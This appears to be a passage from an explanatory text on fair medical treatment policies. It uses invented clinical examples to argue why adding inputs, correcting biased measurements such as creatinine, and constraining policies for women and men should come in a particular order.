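Constraining the policy can only produce results that the present inputs allow. Let R(X) be the set of all pairs of women's and men's values that policies with inputs X can reach. Because a policy can ignore an additional input Z, R(X) is contained in R(X, Z). Adding Z therefore preserves every result a constraint could achieve without it, and may make better results possible.

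In the symptom example, when the symptom is not an input, treating everybody gives men a value of 0.8 and women −0.4. If the policy has no other inputs, it can only vary the share of patients it treats. Requiring equal values for women and men, or requiring that women not be harmed, would then mean treating nobody, for an average value of 0. Asking patients about the symptom and using it as an input gives men 1.2 and women 0.4.

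Correcting measurements comes before adding constraints, because a constraint equalises whatever the data record. If women give worse ratings than men for the same pain, a policy forced to equalise rewards would take treatment from men to close a gap that doesn't exist. Correcting the measurement avoids this. GEMA, for example, replaces creatinine with an estimate of kidney function.

The order of the first two steps is less certain. New information often makes the correction possible. Without another measure of kidney function, for example, nobody could tell that creatinine reads low in women. But if the reward is wrong, the hospital should fix it first, because a wrong reward may make the wrong inputs seem to be missing.

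Some inputs do more harm than good. In the invented pain clinic, the step-goal question raises women's average reward by 0.028 and men's by 0.016. If the burden of answering it daily equals 0.02, the question is worthwhile for women but not for men, and it lowers the overall average in a clinic with mostly male patients. A question about domestic violence or sexual history might help to choose a treatment but drive some patients away. If women skip it more often than men, adding it could widen the gap. Constraining the policy may then be better than collecting more data.

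Adding an input can also harm women when the policy maximises the overall average and is not allowed to use sex. In the earlier example of a treatment that helps only men with a certain marker, adding the marker lowered women's average from 0 to −1.5. Better results for women were still possible, but training maximised only the overall average, so the hospital would need to set a minimum standard for women as soon as it added the marker.

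For donor livers and other scarce treatments, better inputs show who would benefit most but don't settle how to weigh one group's gains against another's, so a constraint on the policy may be necessary from the start. Fixing the inputs first also takes time. If a policy already in use is harming women, the hospital should immediately stop using it for them or impose a minimum standard, and look for the missing input afterwards.
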